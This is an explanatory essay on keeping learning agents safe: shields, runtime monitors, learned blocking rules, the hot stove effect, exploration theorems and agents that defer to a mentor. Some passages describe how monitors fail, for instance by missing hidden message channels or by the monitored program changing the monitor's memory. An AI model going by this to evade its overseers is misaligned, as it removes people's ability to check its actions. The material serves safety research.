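Halting a program doesn't necessarily halt the machine it controls. Suppose the robot near the ledge keeps moving at its current speed when it receives no commands. If a monitor halts its program at speed 3, the robot will go over the edge no matter how many free cells it has. Designers therefore have to model halting as an action with its own consequences. Here halting is always a bad action, so the filter needs to make the robot brake instead.

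A post-posed shield can do this because it replaces the action. Basin and colleagues also mention monitors, proposed by Ligatti and others, that can insert and suppress actions as well as halt the program. A monitor that could deliver the answer itself might meet a deadline that a halting monitor can't enforce. But it would have to produce the answer, which is much harder than detecting that the answer is late.

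### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. Suppose a designer assumes the floor is dry, and the shield lets the robot reach speed 3 with three free cells left. The robot brakes but slides one extra cell, which leaves it at the edge with speed 2. The shield followed its rule at every step, but it has no safe action left.

Alshiekh and colleagues require their shields to work only in environments that fit the model. If something happens that the model rules out, the backward computation counts it as a win for the agent. In their version for the water tank, the shield then enters a state from which the agent can't lose, so it stops blocking anything. This makes sense mathematically, because the guarantee no longer applies, but it would be dangerous in a real tank. A designer could use the same event to raise an alarm and switch to a cautious backup policy, though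 no one could prove the backup safe without a correct model.

A monitor can also fail because it doesn't recognise the action it is supposed to block. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that a ban on sending works only if the monitor covers all of them. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's memory.

Working out everything that may happen is sometimes impractical. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it from time to time. A hit works only when the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground, and the ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Once the ball no longer rises to 4 metres, the agent can never hit it again, so the ball is certain to stop, although it will bounce more than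 a dozen times first.

The height and speed of the ball vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states. Brorholt and colleagues divide these states into small regions, simulate each action from a sample of points in each region to see where it may lead, and then apply the backward method to the regions. The resulting shields worked well in tests, but they can't guarantee safety because the simulations may miss a possible outcome, in which case a shield may allow an action it should have blocked. A cautious model errs the other way, by including too many outcomes, which leads to false blocks.

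### Rules about speed and force

In the ledge example, the robot couldn't brake any harder. Suppose instead that it can stop instantly, but changing its speed by more than one cell per step would make it drop its parcel. The risk to the parcel comes from how quickly the robot's speed changes, not from any single position.

Cano and colleagues extended shields to rules of this kind in August 2026. Their method covers limits on speed, on acceleration, on jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and so on. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is the robot's position at step *t* and each step lasts one unit of time, then

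speed = *s<sub>t</sub>* − *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

acceleration = *s<sub>t</sub>* − 2*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *s*<sub>*t*−2</sub>

jerk = *s<sub>t</sub>* − 3*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + 3*s*<sub>*t*−2</sub> − *s*<sub>*t*−3</sub>

A rule of order *k* depends on *k* + 1 consecutive positions. A speed limit has order 1, an acceleration limit has order 2, and a jerk limit has order 3. One of the positions is the robot's next one, so the shield has to store only the last *k*, including the present one. The parcel rule has order 2. The last two positions give the robot's location and speed, which is the same information as in the original example. The dead ends are also the same. A robot with speed 3 and two free cells must either fall or throw off its parcel.

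Cano and colleagues prove that a shield sometimes needs all *k* positions. In their game, the environment shows the agent a 0 or a 1, then sends it down a corridor of *k* − 1 identical cells. At the end, the agent has to repeat the digit. An agent that remembers only the last *k* − 1 positions remembers only the corridor, so it can't be right in both cases.

The number of possible histories grows quickly with *k*. A road with 100 positions has 10,000 pairs of positions and a million triples. Cano and colleagues reduce the work by adding the rules one at a time. Their program first finds the positions from which the vehicle can avoid the wall. When it adds the speed limit, it considers only pairs that end in one of these positions, and when it adds the acceleration limit, it considers only triples that end in one of the remaining pairs. This doesn't make the shield less permissive, because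 if the vehicle can't avoid breaking the simpler rules after a given history, adding more rules can't make that history safe.

They tested this on a simulated car on a grid. In one of the larger problems, a standard method that stores *k* + 1 positions failed to finish within 60 seconds. Storing only *k* positions took 48 seconds and about 2.5 gigabytes of memory, while adding the rules in order took 19 seconds and just under 1 gigabyte, because it discarded about 90% of the candidates at each of the higher levels. In a problem where the simpler rules eliminated no candidates, adding them in order was slightly slower, at 3.9 seconds compared with 3.7. One problem was too large for all three methods.

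The shields with more rules also made the car drive more slowly and turn less sharply. A limit on acceleration also affects speed, because a car that can't brake hard must start slowing down earlier. Cano and colleagues tested the shields on a simplified car that moves in steps between grid points, and they leave open how the shields would affect a vehicle that moves continuously.

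## How does an agent learn what to block, and how much must it remember?

An agent can learn what to block by keeping a short record of its recent states and, whenever something goes wrong, storing the ones that came just before. The memory needed depends mainly on how many states the agent can be in and whether one rule can cover many of them. An agent with an accurate model of its world could work out its dead ends in advance, as the makers of shields do, but many agents have no such model and must learn from experience.

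### Storing what came before a mistake

Minsky's censor keeps this record in a short-term memory and copies it into a long-term one after a mistake. Suppose the diner's short-term memory holds four states: sitting down at the table, wanting the salt, seeing it behind a lit candle, and stretching an arm towards it. If the diner gets burned and stores all four, merely sitting down to dinner will trigger the censor. The agent therefore has to separate the states that lead to burns from those that happened to come before one. Minsky's memo doesn't explain how, but the agent could keep count:

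risk of *s* = (times that harm followed *s* within *k* steps) ÷ (times the agent was in *s*)

An agent might estimate the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 for sitting down and 1 in 3 for stretching an arm past a lit candle, so only the second is worth blocking.

In 2016, Zachary Lipton and colleagues built something close to this for reinforcement learning. Their agent stored the states from the last few steps before each catastrophe and trained a neural network to predict how likely a catastrophe was to follow soon. It gave risky actions a lower value instead of blocking them. They wanted a separate record of danger because ordinary learning agents tend to forget. Once an agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops encountering examples of it, and further learning can gradually erase what it learned until it repeats the mistake. Later researchers trained similar models on records of language-model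 agents.

Minsky also suggested that laughter might help people learn from their mistakes. It interrupts an absurd line of thought but also fixes attention on it, which might keep the thought in short-term memory until a censor has learned it. He didn't test this conjecture.

### Does the memory grow exponentially?

In *Censors*, Minsky argued that a censor can't act arbitrarily early. The earlier it acts, the more paths to the unwanted state it must block, and the memory this requires grows exponentially. He concluded that censors alone can't solve a complex problem and that the agent also needs a positive plan.

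If the danger depends only on the present state, the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there, so one mark per state is enough. Suppose five different states lead directly to each state. Then 5<sup>8</sup> = 390,625 eight-step paths lead to a bad state, but many of them may pass through the same states. In a world with 10,000 states, the agent will never need more than 10,000 marks, no matter how many steps before the bad state the censor acts.

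The difference can be large. Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time, in any of four directions, on a big open grid with a hole in it.

| Steps back from the hole | Paths into the hole | Other cells within that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 40 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 144 |

An agent standing next to the hole can still walk away, so it only has to block the final step and needs far fewer than 144 marks. The robot that can't brake quickly has to act earlier, but with a top speed of 5 it has only 20 dead ends (0 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 10, for speeds 1 to 5), even if the row leading to the ledge is a million cells long.

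Minsky's claim holds if the danger depends on the whole route. An agent that has made eight choices with five options each may have to distinguish all 390,625 histories if every choice affects what is safe now. Usually much less of the past matters. For example, a monitor that stops a program from sending messages after it has read a file has to remember only whether the program has read a file.

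His conclusion about plans holds more generally. A robot that never moves won't go over a ledge, but it won't deliver its parcel. Censors could replace a plan only by blocking every option except the right one at each step. Suppose an agent has five options at each of eight steps, and only one sequence reaches the goal. The censors would have to block four options at each step of that sequence, or 32 in all, while a plan would record eight choices.

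Storing 32 blocks is easy, but learning them from failure may not be. If no two sequences share a state, the agent would have to try all 312,500 sequences that begin with a wrong step before it could be sure that it should block all four wrong first steps. In this case, the number of mistakes the agent has to make grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

### When there are too many states to list

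Storing one mark per state still takes a lot of memory if the number of states is enormous. An agent that describes its situation with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the candle is lit, can be in 2<sup>20</sup> states, or just over a million. Each further feature doubles the number, so 30 features give more than a billion. Minsky was writing about states of mind, and he thought a mind has a great many parts, so he had good reason to worry about memory. He guessed that each person might accumulate millions of censor memories, though he thought that avoiding the paradoxes of formal logic would take far fewer, because people rarely discover a new paradox.

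The agent can save memory by generalising. A rule that blocks reaching when "the candle is lit" and "the salt is behind it" depends on only two of the 20 features, so it covers a quarter of the states and replaces 262,144 separate marks, most of them for states the agent has never been in.

But a single burn doesn't show which features mattered. Any subset of the 20 could be the cause, which leaves about a million possible rules. If the diner blames the candle alone, the rule will block reaching for the salt at every candlelit dinner, even when the salt is next to the diner's plate. If the diner stores all 20 features, the rule will block only an exact repetition, so the diner could get burned again if the tablecloth changes. The most useful further evidence is a case that differs from the burn in only one feature but has a different outcome, such as a safe reach with the candle lit and the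 salt in front of it.

Minsky gives the example of a child who notices that ten is nearly eleven, eleven is nearly twelve, and so on, which seems to prove that ten is nearly a hundred. He thought that people learn not to repeat a "nearly" step more than a few times, and eventually suspect that they shouldn't repeat any kind of inference too often. This broader rule takes less memory than a separate limit for each kind of inference, but it would also block long calculations in which every step is sound. Minsky saw no elegant way to decide how many steps are too many.

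### Rules with exceptions

When a general rule fails, an agent can keep it and add an exception instead of weakening it. *Learning by Augmenting Rules and Accumulating Censors* (Winston, 1982) describes a program that learned if-then rules from worked examples and could attach "unless" conditions to them. For example, a diner might have the rule "if you want something on the table, reach straight for it". After getting burned, the diner could add "unless a flame is in the way".

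An "unless" condition blocks the rule only when the facts at hand directly show that it is true. A second rule can help establish this, such as "if a lit candle stands between you and the object, a flame is in the way". Winston called such a rule a censor, and his program could learn censors too. They are censors in Minsky's sense if they block the rule that would have proposed the action.

Checking whether an exception to a rule applies takes time. In *Variable Precision Logic*, Michalski and Winston (1985) proposed that an agent in a hurry could skip this check and do it later if it can. They intended this for rules with rare exceptions. Each rule has one measure of certainty for when the agent knows the exception doesn't apply and another for when it hasn't checked.

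Haddawy (1986), in *Implementation of and Experiments with a Variable Precision Logic Inference System*, turned this into a working program. In one of his examples, a self-driving car has to work out whether it can stop before hitting an obstacle. The rule is

if the car isn't going too fast for the distance, it can stop in time, unless the road or the brakes are in poor condition.

The program gives each statement a lowest and a highest probability. The chance that the car isn't going too fast is between 85% and 95%. The car is also at a construction site and can probably hear pebbles hitting its underside, which suggests gravel. Two further rules turn this evidence into a chance of at least 64.8% that the road is poor. The program has no information about the brakes, so it can't rule out an exception, and the highest probability of an exception is 100%. If it checks the exceptions, it calculates

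lowest chance of stopping = 0.85 × (1 − 1) = 0

highest chance of stopping = 1 − 0.85 × 0.648 ≈ 0.45

With a limit of 0.05 seconds, the program doesn't have time to find out about the gravel. It falls back on the certainties for an unchecked exception, which are 0.85 that the car can stop and 0.1 that it can't:

lowest chance of stopping = 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

highest chance of stopping = 1 − 0.85 × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

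So the car concludes that it can probably stop, although the evidence it already has makes this doubtful. The full check took only about 0.08 seconds on a 1980s computer. Skipping exceptions is reasonable when they are rare and mistakes do little harm, but a car may be in an emergency because something unusual has happened. A safer design would assume that any exception it hasn't had time to check applies, though it would also block more acceptable actions.

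### Learning from failed searches

A program can also generalise from failure without creating any false blocks if it can prove why it failed. In constraint solving, a program must assign values to several variables without breaking any rules. When it gets stuck, it can record the combination of values responsible, called a nogood. Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman used this idea at MIT in the 1970s in a program for analysing electronic circuits.

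Suppose a program has to schedule 20 talks, each in the morning or the afternoon. After placing ten, it can't place the eleventh, because that speaker is giving talk 3 in the morning and chairing talk 7 in the afternoon. If the program traces the failure to talks 3 and 7, it can rule out every timetable that puts talk 3 in the morning and talk 7 in the afternoon. None of these timetables could work, and they make up a quarter of the million or so that are possible. Recording all ten placements instead would be almost useless, since the program is unlikely to try the same ten again.

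Planning is harder because the program has to find a sequence of actions of unknown length. In 2016, Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann published a method that lets a planner learn, while it searches, to recognise dead ends, which are states from which it can't reach the goal. The planner starts with a fast test that considers only small groups of facts at a time and so misses some dead ends. When the planner finds a missed dead end by exploring everything that can follow from it, it adds larger groups of facts to the test until the test detects that state.

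The improved test also detects dead ends that the planner hasn't visited. For example, if a truck has too little fuel to complete two deliveries, that will be true wherever the other trucks are. The test can miss dead ends, but it never rejects a state from which the goal is still reachable. This guarantee, like a shield's, requires a correct model of what each action does.

### When checking costs more than it saves

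A learned block saves time only if the agent doesn't spend even more time checking whether it applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state this condition for PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learned rules to guide its own search. Steven Minton called the difficulty the utility problem and measured a rule's worth roughly as follows:

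utility = (average time saved when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average time spent checking it

Suppose a rule saves 40 ms each time it blocks a useless option, but applies to only one decision in 50, so it saves an average of 0.8 ms per decision. If checking the rule takes 1 ms at every decision, the program is faster without it, even though the rule is correct.

PRODIGY learned by explaining why a choice had failed and turning the explanation into a rule that rejected similar choices. It then simplified the rule and tracked how much time the rule took to check and how much it saved. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) reports the results from Minton's 1988 book. PRODIGY typically discarded about 80% of the rules it learned. With the rest, it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, and nearly as fast as with hand-written rules. The tests covered several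 hundred problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop.

Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, and few from successes. This seems to support Minsky's view that negative expertise matters a great deal. But Zito-Wolf points out that PRODIGY had more opportunities to learn from failure than from success, and that the book doesn't report how many rules of each kind it had learned before discarding most of them. Oren Etzioni suggested another reason, that explanations of success in these particular problems tended to be recursive, and recursive explanations rarely produce efficient rules.

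The speed-up was also smaller than one might hope, and Zito-Wolf found no clear sign of an exponential advantage in the overall results, although some individual examples showed it. Such an advantage can arise when a rule removes options at every step. For example, reducing the options from five to four at each of eight steps cuts the number of sequences from 390,625 to 65,536, and the advantage keeps growing with longer problems.

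Kim and Rosenbloom (1996) divide the utility problem into two parts. The first is that a single rule may take a great deal of computation to check. The second is that the average computation needed for checking may grow as the agent learns more rules. *CORGI* (2025) gives an extreme example of the first. If a rule applies to any *K* different objects out of *N*, it can match in about *N*<sup>*K*</sup> ways. With five objects out of 100, one rule can have roughly 10 billion matches.

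*Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* examined several large learning programs, one of which learned 113,938 rules. It found that the standard methods for checking rules scaled badly, partly because each change in the situation affected more rules as the total grew. Better matching methods later removed much of this growth.

Generalising can therefore save memory but take more time. An agent can look up one exact state in a table quickly, however long the table is, whereas a general rule may require it to compare many objects and features. It is also hard to tell which rules are worth keeping. Zito-Wolf notes that useless rules can make good ones look worse by reducing the savings that PRODIGY attributes to them. *COMPOSER* describes a later system that uses statistics to weigh the time a rule saves against the time it adds.

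### Learning a shield from experience

Nogoods and PRODIGY's rules require a correct description of the problem. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, built shields for agents that start without such a description. Their program records each sequence of actions and results as a path in a branching tree, then merges points that seem to behave alike to form a model with fewer states. It computes a shield from this model by working backwards from the harm, and regularly updates the model and the shield as the agent learns.

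Merging lets the shield block an action that the agent has never tried in a given state. If two places in a maze have looked the same so far, and turning left in one led to a crash, the shield can block turning left in the other. But early in training, two places may look the same only because the agent knows so little about them. The standard merging method combines states unless there is evidence that they differ, so the shield would block many harmless actions. Waga and colleagues instead merge two states only if they share a long enough sequence of actions and results. They also let the agent try any action whose result the model doesn't yet contain.

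They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, training 30 agents on each. On average, the agents with learned shields had the fewest harmful episodes in every task. Compared with ordinary learning, the shield reduced harmful episodes by about 77% in a car-racing task, but by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid where a robot had to avoid the walls and another robot.

The grid task also shows how wrong generalisations can reduce performance. After training, agents that had learned with a shield earned an average reward of 0.07 and completed 73% of test episodes without harm, while ordinary agents earned 0.37 and completed 80%. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had blocked useful exploration as well as harmful exploration. In most of the other tasks, however, the shield improved the final result. For example, simulated taxis trained with a shield completed every test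 episode safely, while those trained without one completed 57% safely.

An earlier method for unknown environments, called safe padding, was worse than the learned shields at preventing harm during training. It doesn't merge states, so it generalises less. It also treats a state as unsafe if even one action there might lead to harm. This often left the agent with no actions classed as safe, and it then explored as if it had no filter. However, the learned shields took longer to compute, adding about two and a half hours to training in a driving task.

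Waga and colleagues prove that their shield prevents all violations once the learned model correctly covers everything the real environment can do. Before then, the shield has no such guarantee. The proof also assumes that the same actions by the agent and its environment always have the same result.

### Does an agent have to fail first?

An agent that learns only from its own failures can't block a new kind of dangerous action until that action has harmed it at least once. Before that, nothing in its record distinguishes the action from a harmless one. The 5,623 harmful episodes in the grid task did no real damage because they were simulated, but a real robot might not survive the first.

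Rare dangers are especially hard to learn about. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm each time, an agent has a 37% chance of taking it 1,000 times without any harm, and would then have no evidence from its own record that the action is dangerous.

The agent can sometimes learn from a warning sign before any harm occurs. In the car-racing task, the harm was spinning off the road indefinitely. The researchers built the shield to prevent the car from staying off the road for several steps in a row, which tends to lead to spinning. The agent could therefore learn from leaving the road briefly, but it relied partly on the researchers' knowledge because they had to choose the warning sign.

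An agent can fail in a simulation without doing much harm, and it can run the simulation in its own head. PRODIGY's failures were of this kind, since a plan that didn't work used only computing time. Minsky mentions a child who joked about a rubber spoon, apparently having realised that the food would fall off. The child may have learned something about spoons without spilling anything. But an agent can learn only about the dangers that the simulation includes. A child who didn't know that rubber bends wouldn't see the problem, and a robot trained on a dry simulated floor won't learn how to avoid sliding on a wet one.

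Demonstrations show an agent what works, but they rarely show what to avoid or why. If a robot learns from a person who always walks around a ledge, it has no examples to follow when a small error takes it near the edge. A person can help more by watching the agent and stepping in. In 2017, William Saunders and colleagues had someone oversee an agent for about four hours as it learned to play Atari video games, blocking any action that would have caused a catastrophe. They then trained a program to imitate the person's decisions and block actions in their place. This method prevented every catastrophe when the dangerous situations were easy to recognise, but only some when they were more complex.

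People can also give the agent a rule, so that it doesn't have to see anyone fail. Minsky compared paradoxes to the signs that warn drivers about sharp turns and skaters about thin ice, and he thought that jokes serve partly to pass on knowledge about mistakes. A rule can protect the agent starting with its first action, even against dangers too rare for it to discover alone. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the danger and describe it in terms the agent can recognise, because a warning about thin ice is of little use to a skater who can't tell how thick the ice is.

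## What does an agent lose by never trying what it blocks?

An agent that never tries what it blocks loses any reward those actions would have brought. It also loses the evidence that could show a block was a mistake, so a mistaken block can last forever. But some actions do harm that the agent can't undo, so to do well it needs a way to find out which actions are safe without trying them all.

### Why false blocks last

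Suppose an option gives 2 points with probability 0.6 and takes away 1 point otherwise. It is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the agent should keep taking it. But an agent that bars the option after its first loss will do so within five tries about 92% of the time, since the chance of five wins in a row is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. On average it takes the option 2.5 times and gains 2 points in total, whereas taking it 100 times would have gained about 80.

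An agent that blocks a good option by mistake can't correct the error, because it learns about the option only by trying it. Once it stops trying, its record of the option stays the same whether the option is good or bad.

A less hasty agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it adds up its winnings and bars the option only if the total falls below zero. Let *q* be the chance that this ever happens. The agent either loses on its first try, or wins 2 points and then has to drop by a point three times to get below zero, so

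*q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*<sup>3</sup>

which gives *q* ≈ 0.46. Nearly half of such agents would permanently give up a good option. The opposite mistake corrects itself. If the option were bad, an agent with some early luck would keep trying it until its total fell below zero.

Denrell and March (2001) called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. The effect can make agents look as if they dislike risk. No agent blocks an option that always pays 0.8 points, because it never produces a loss, but many block a risky option that is worth just as much. The effect also biases learning against new activities, which may go badly at first but improve with practice.

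Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. If the agent in the example must try the option five times before barring it, the chance that it ever does so falls from 46% to about 14%. But if the option really is bad, losing 0.8 points per try on average, the agent loses an average of 4 points over the five required tries.

The bias can arise even without a complete block. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who only choose an option less often when they think it is worse. They still collect less evidence about options they underestimate than about options they overestimate.

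*Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, reports that executives who had worked for firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory, although they may simply have learned something true about risk. It also reports that people tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are, perhaps because someone who distrusts strangers avoids them and never finds out whether they can be trusted. Friends and bosses can break the pattern by getting people to do things they would otherwise avoid.

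Animals can also keep avoiding something after the danger has gone. In 1953, Richard Solomon and colleagues reported training dogs to jump over a barrier when a signal warned of a severe electric shock. Many of the dogs kept jumping long after the researchers switched off the shock. A dog that jumps every time never discovers that staying put has become safe. In later experiments with rats, avoidance faded faster when researchers blocked the escape route and the rats had to stay and find out that no shock came. Lack of evidence may not fully explain why avoidance lasts, since in some experiments animals that are free to escape stop avoiding much sooner.

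### Trying again when harm is permanent

An agent can reduce this loss by letting each block lapse after a while. If it bars the option for ten steps after every loss and then tries it again, it earns an average of 2 points every 12.5 steps, or 0.16 points per step. That is much less than the 0.8 it would average without blocking, but more than the zero it would average with a permanent block. If the option were bad, with a 60% chance of losing 2 points and a 40% chance of winning 1, the agent would lose about 0.11 points per step by retrying it.

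Retrying a blocked action is reasonable when a mistake loses the agent a point or two, but not when a mistake can destroy it. If each retry has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 retries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this problem into a general argument in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider an agent that acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that can never start again. The value of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less, scaled so that a value of 1 means a reward of 1 at every future step.

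1. The agent comes with a guarantee that it will eventually behave optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. In symbols, *V*\* − *V*<sup>π</sup> shrinks to zero, where *V*\* is the best value available from the agent's present position and *V*<sup>π</sup> is the value of its own policy.
2. In the environment the agent is actually in, its value never approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.
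3. It follows that the agent tries everything. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, the agent will carry out every possible course of action there, and will do so infinitely many times.
4. Situations keep recurring in which some course of action would destroy the agent with at least a fixed probability *ε*.
5. The agent therefore takes that course of action again and again. Its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks to zero.

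The argument depends mostly on step 3. Suppose the agent presses a red button ten times, gets nothing, and never presses it again. Everything it has seen also fits another environment, in which the eleventh press brings perfect rewards forever. The agent would behave the same way there, so it would never press the button an eleventh time and would always fall well short of the best available value, which would break the guarantee. An agent with the guarantee must therefore press the button again, and the same reasoning applies after any number of presses.

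If step 4 fails, the agent survives only because it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a psychiatric hospital who isn't allowed a pen, because an agent that has no means of harming itself usually can't do many other things either. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated.

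This is striking because the guarantee is so weak. It compares the agent only with the best any agent could do from the same position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if it does as well as possible there. But the theorem gives no estimate of how long the agent will last, which could be far longer than anyone plans to use it.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Another option is to give up the guarantee. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

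AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable environment by its probability, may also stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that it never switches to 1. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never switch rises to 102 in 103, and another try is no longer worth giving up the certain 0.5. If the action then switches at step 200, the agent will never find out, even though it makes the best possible use of its evidence.

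### Can a filter cost nothing?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. It proves that a learning agent can avoid every disaster and still do as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

Their theorem is about a perfect filter, which replaces an action with a safe one only if the action could lead to a failure or a dead end. This is in effect the most permissive post-posed shield.

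The proof treats the filter as part of the world. The agent then faces an ordinary learning problem in which no action is dangerous, so a method that normally finds the best policy will find it here too. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged and turns every other policy into a safe one. The best policy with the filter therefore performs exactly as well as the best safe policy without it. If the agent's learned policy falls short of that performance by a small amount, it will fall short by no more than that amount when it acts in the real world through the same filter.

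The theorem assumes that:

- a perfect filter exists and doesn't change
- the agent always starts in a safe state
- the environment and the rewards follow fixed rules
- the rewards are bounded.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies that never risk failure. An agent that accepted a small risk might earn more reward, at least until it failed. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns. If the filter is stricter than necessary, its false blocks can reduce the agent's reward as much as false blocks the agent might have learned for itself.

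Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. One of their two filters used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a cautious fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car would reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still. They compared these filters with a standard learning method that ended the attempt after any collision, and with a method that limits only the expected amount of harm.

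Across five training runs per task, the car with the simulating filter never broke a safety rule. The neural network made some errors, so its filter allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either unfiltered method. Both filtered agents scored at least as well as the unfiltered ones. On the circle task, the car with the simulating filter also learned faster and scored highest, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

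The results support the theorem, but the filters were only approximately perfect, and the clean record covers only the driving policy's training. Both filters relied on a fallback policy that Oh and colleagues had already trained in a simulator, where crashes do no harm.

### Why both results hold

Cohen and colleagues' agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance, whereas Oh and colleagues' agent has a filter that already separates safe actions from dangerous ones. If one of the forbidden actions would bring perfect rewards forever, the filtered agent will never find out. It therefore lacks the guarantee in step 1, and nothing forces it to try everything. Its own guarantee covers only policies that the filter classifies as safe. The two theorems are therefore compatible, and the remaining question is how the agent or its designer can find out what is safe.

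An agent with no prior information can't work out whether an untried action is good or bad by reasoning alone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, but nothing indicates which is which. No method of choosing can guarantee a good result. Researchers who prove guarantees have to assume that every mistake is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that it can get help.

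Parents combine all three. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child is on its own, it should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to try.

### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploring to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor by letting the mentor take over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because it has only a finite amount to learn, the chance of handing over eventually shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and it may do better because it also plans for itself.

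They tested Mentee in a grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a one in five chance of containing a trap that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged across 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and than three other agents with guarantees like the one in step 1, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

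The proof assumes that the true environment and the mentor's real policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers, and that rewards in the distant future count for little. Mentee's exploration is only as safe as the mentor. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may still misjudge a situation and destroy itself.

A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise every danger, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated or unfamiliar to think of, and may not recognise the danger when the agent proposes it. Letting the mentor act, unlike a veto, makes use of this unnoticed avoidance.

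How often does an agent need to ask? Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask at any step what the mentor would do. They assume local generalisation, which means that if the mentor would choose an action in one situation, that action is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. For example, the right treatment for a patient with a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is probably also reasonable for one with a spot of 3.1 millimetres. In symbols,

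|*μ*(*x*, π(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *x* and *x*′

Here *μ*(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *x*, π is the mentor's policy, and *L* limits how quickly the risk can change.

They first prove that this isn't enough. Suppose the possible situations form a line divided into 10,000 equal sections, with two actions available. In each section one action is perfectly safe, but the agent can't infer from one section which action is safe in another. If *L* is 1 and the line has length 1, a wrong guess has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, on average. But an agent that faces a million situations and asks only 500 questions has to guess in at least 95% of the sections, and it will be wrong in about half of those. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is less than 1 in 100,000, although the mentor is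 never in danger. More generally, if the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks to zero, there are always cases in which catastrophe becomes almost certain as the number of steps grows.

The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples. It then learns to predict the mentor's choices from earlier answers. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks the mentor. Learning makes wrong predictions rare, and checking makes the remaining ones less dangerous. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the planned number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

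The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. Falling into a trap therefore counts against the agent, unlike in Cohen and colleagues' guarantee. The agent's average shortfall per step still shrinks to zero.

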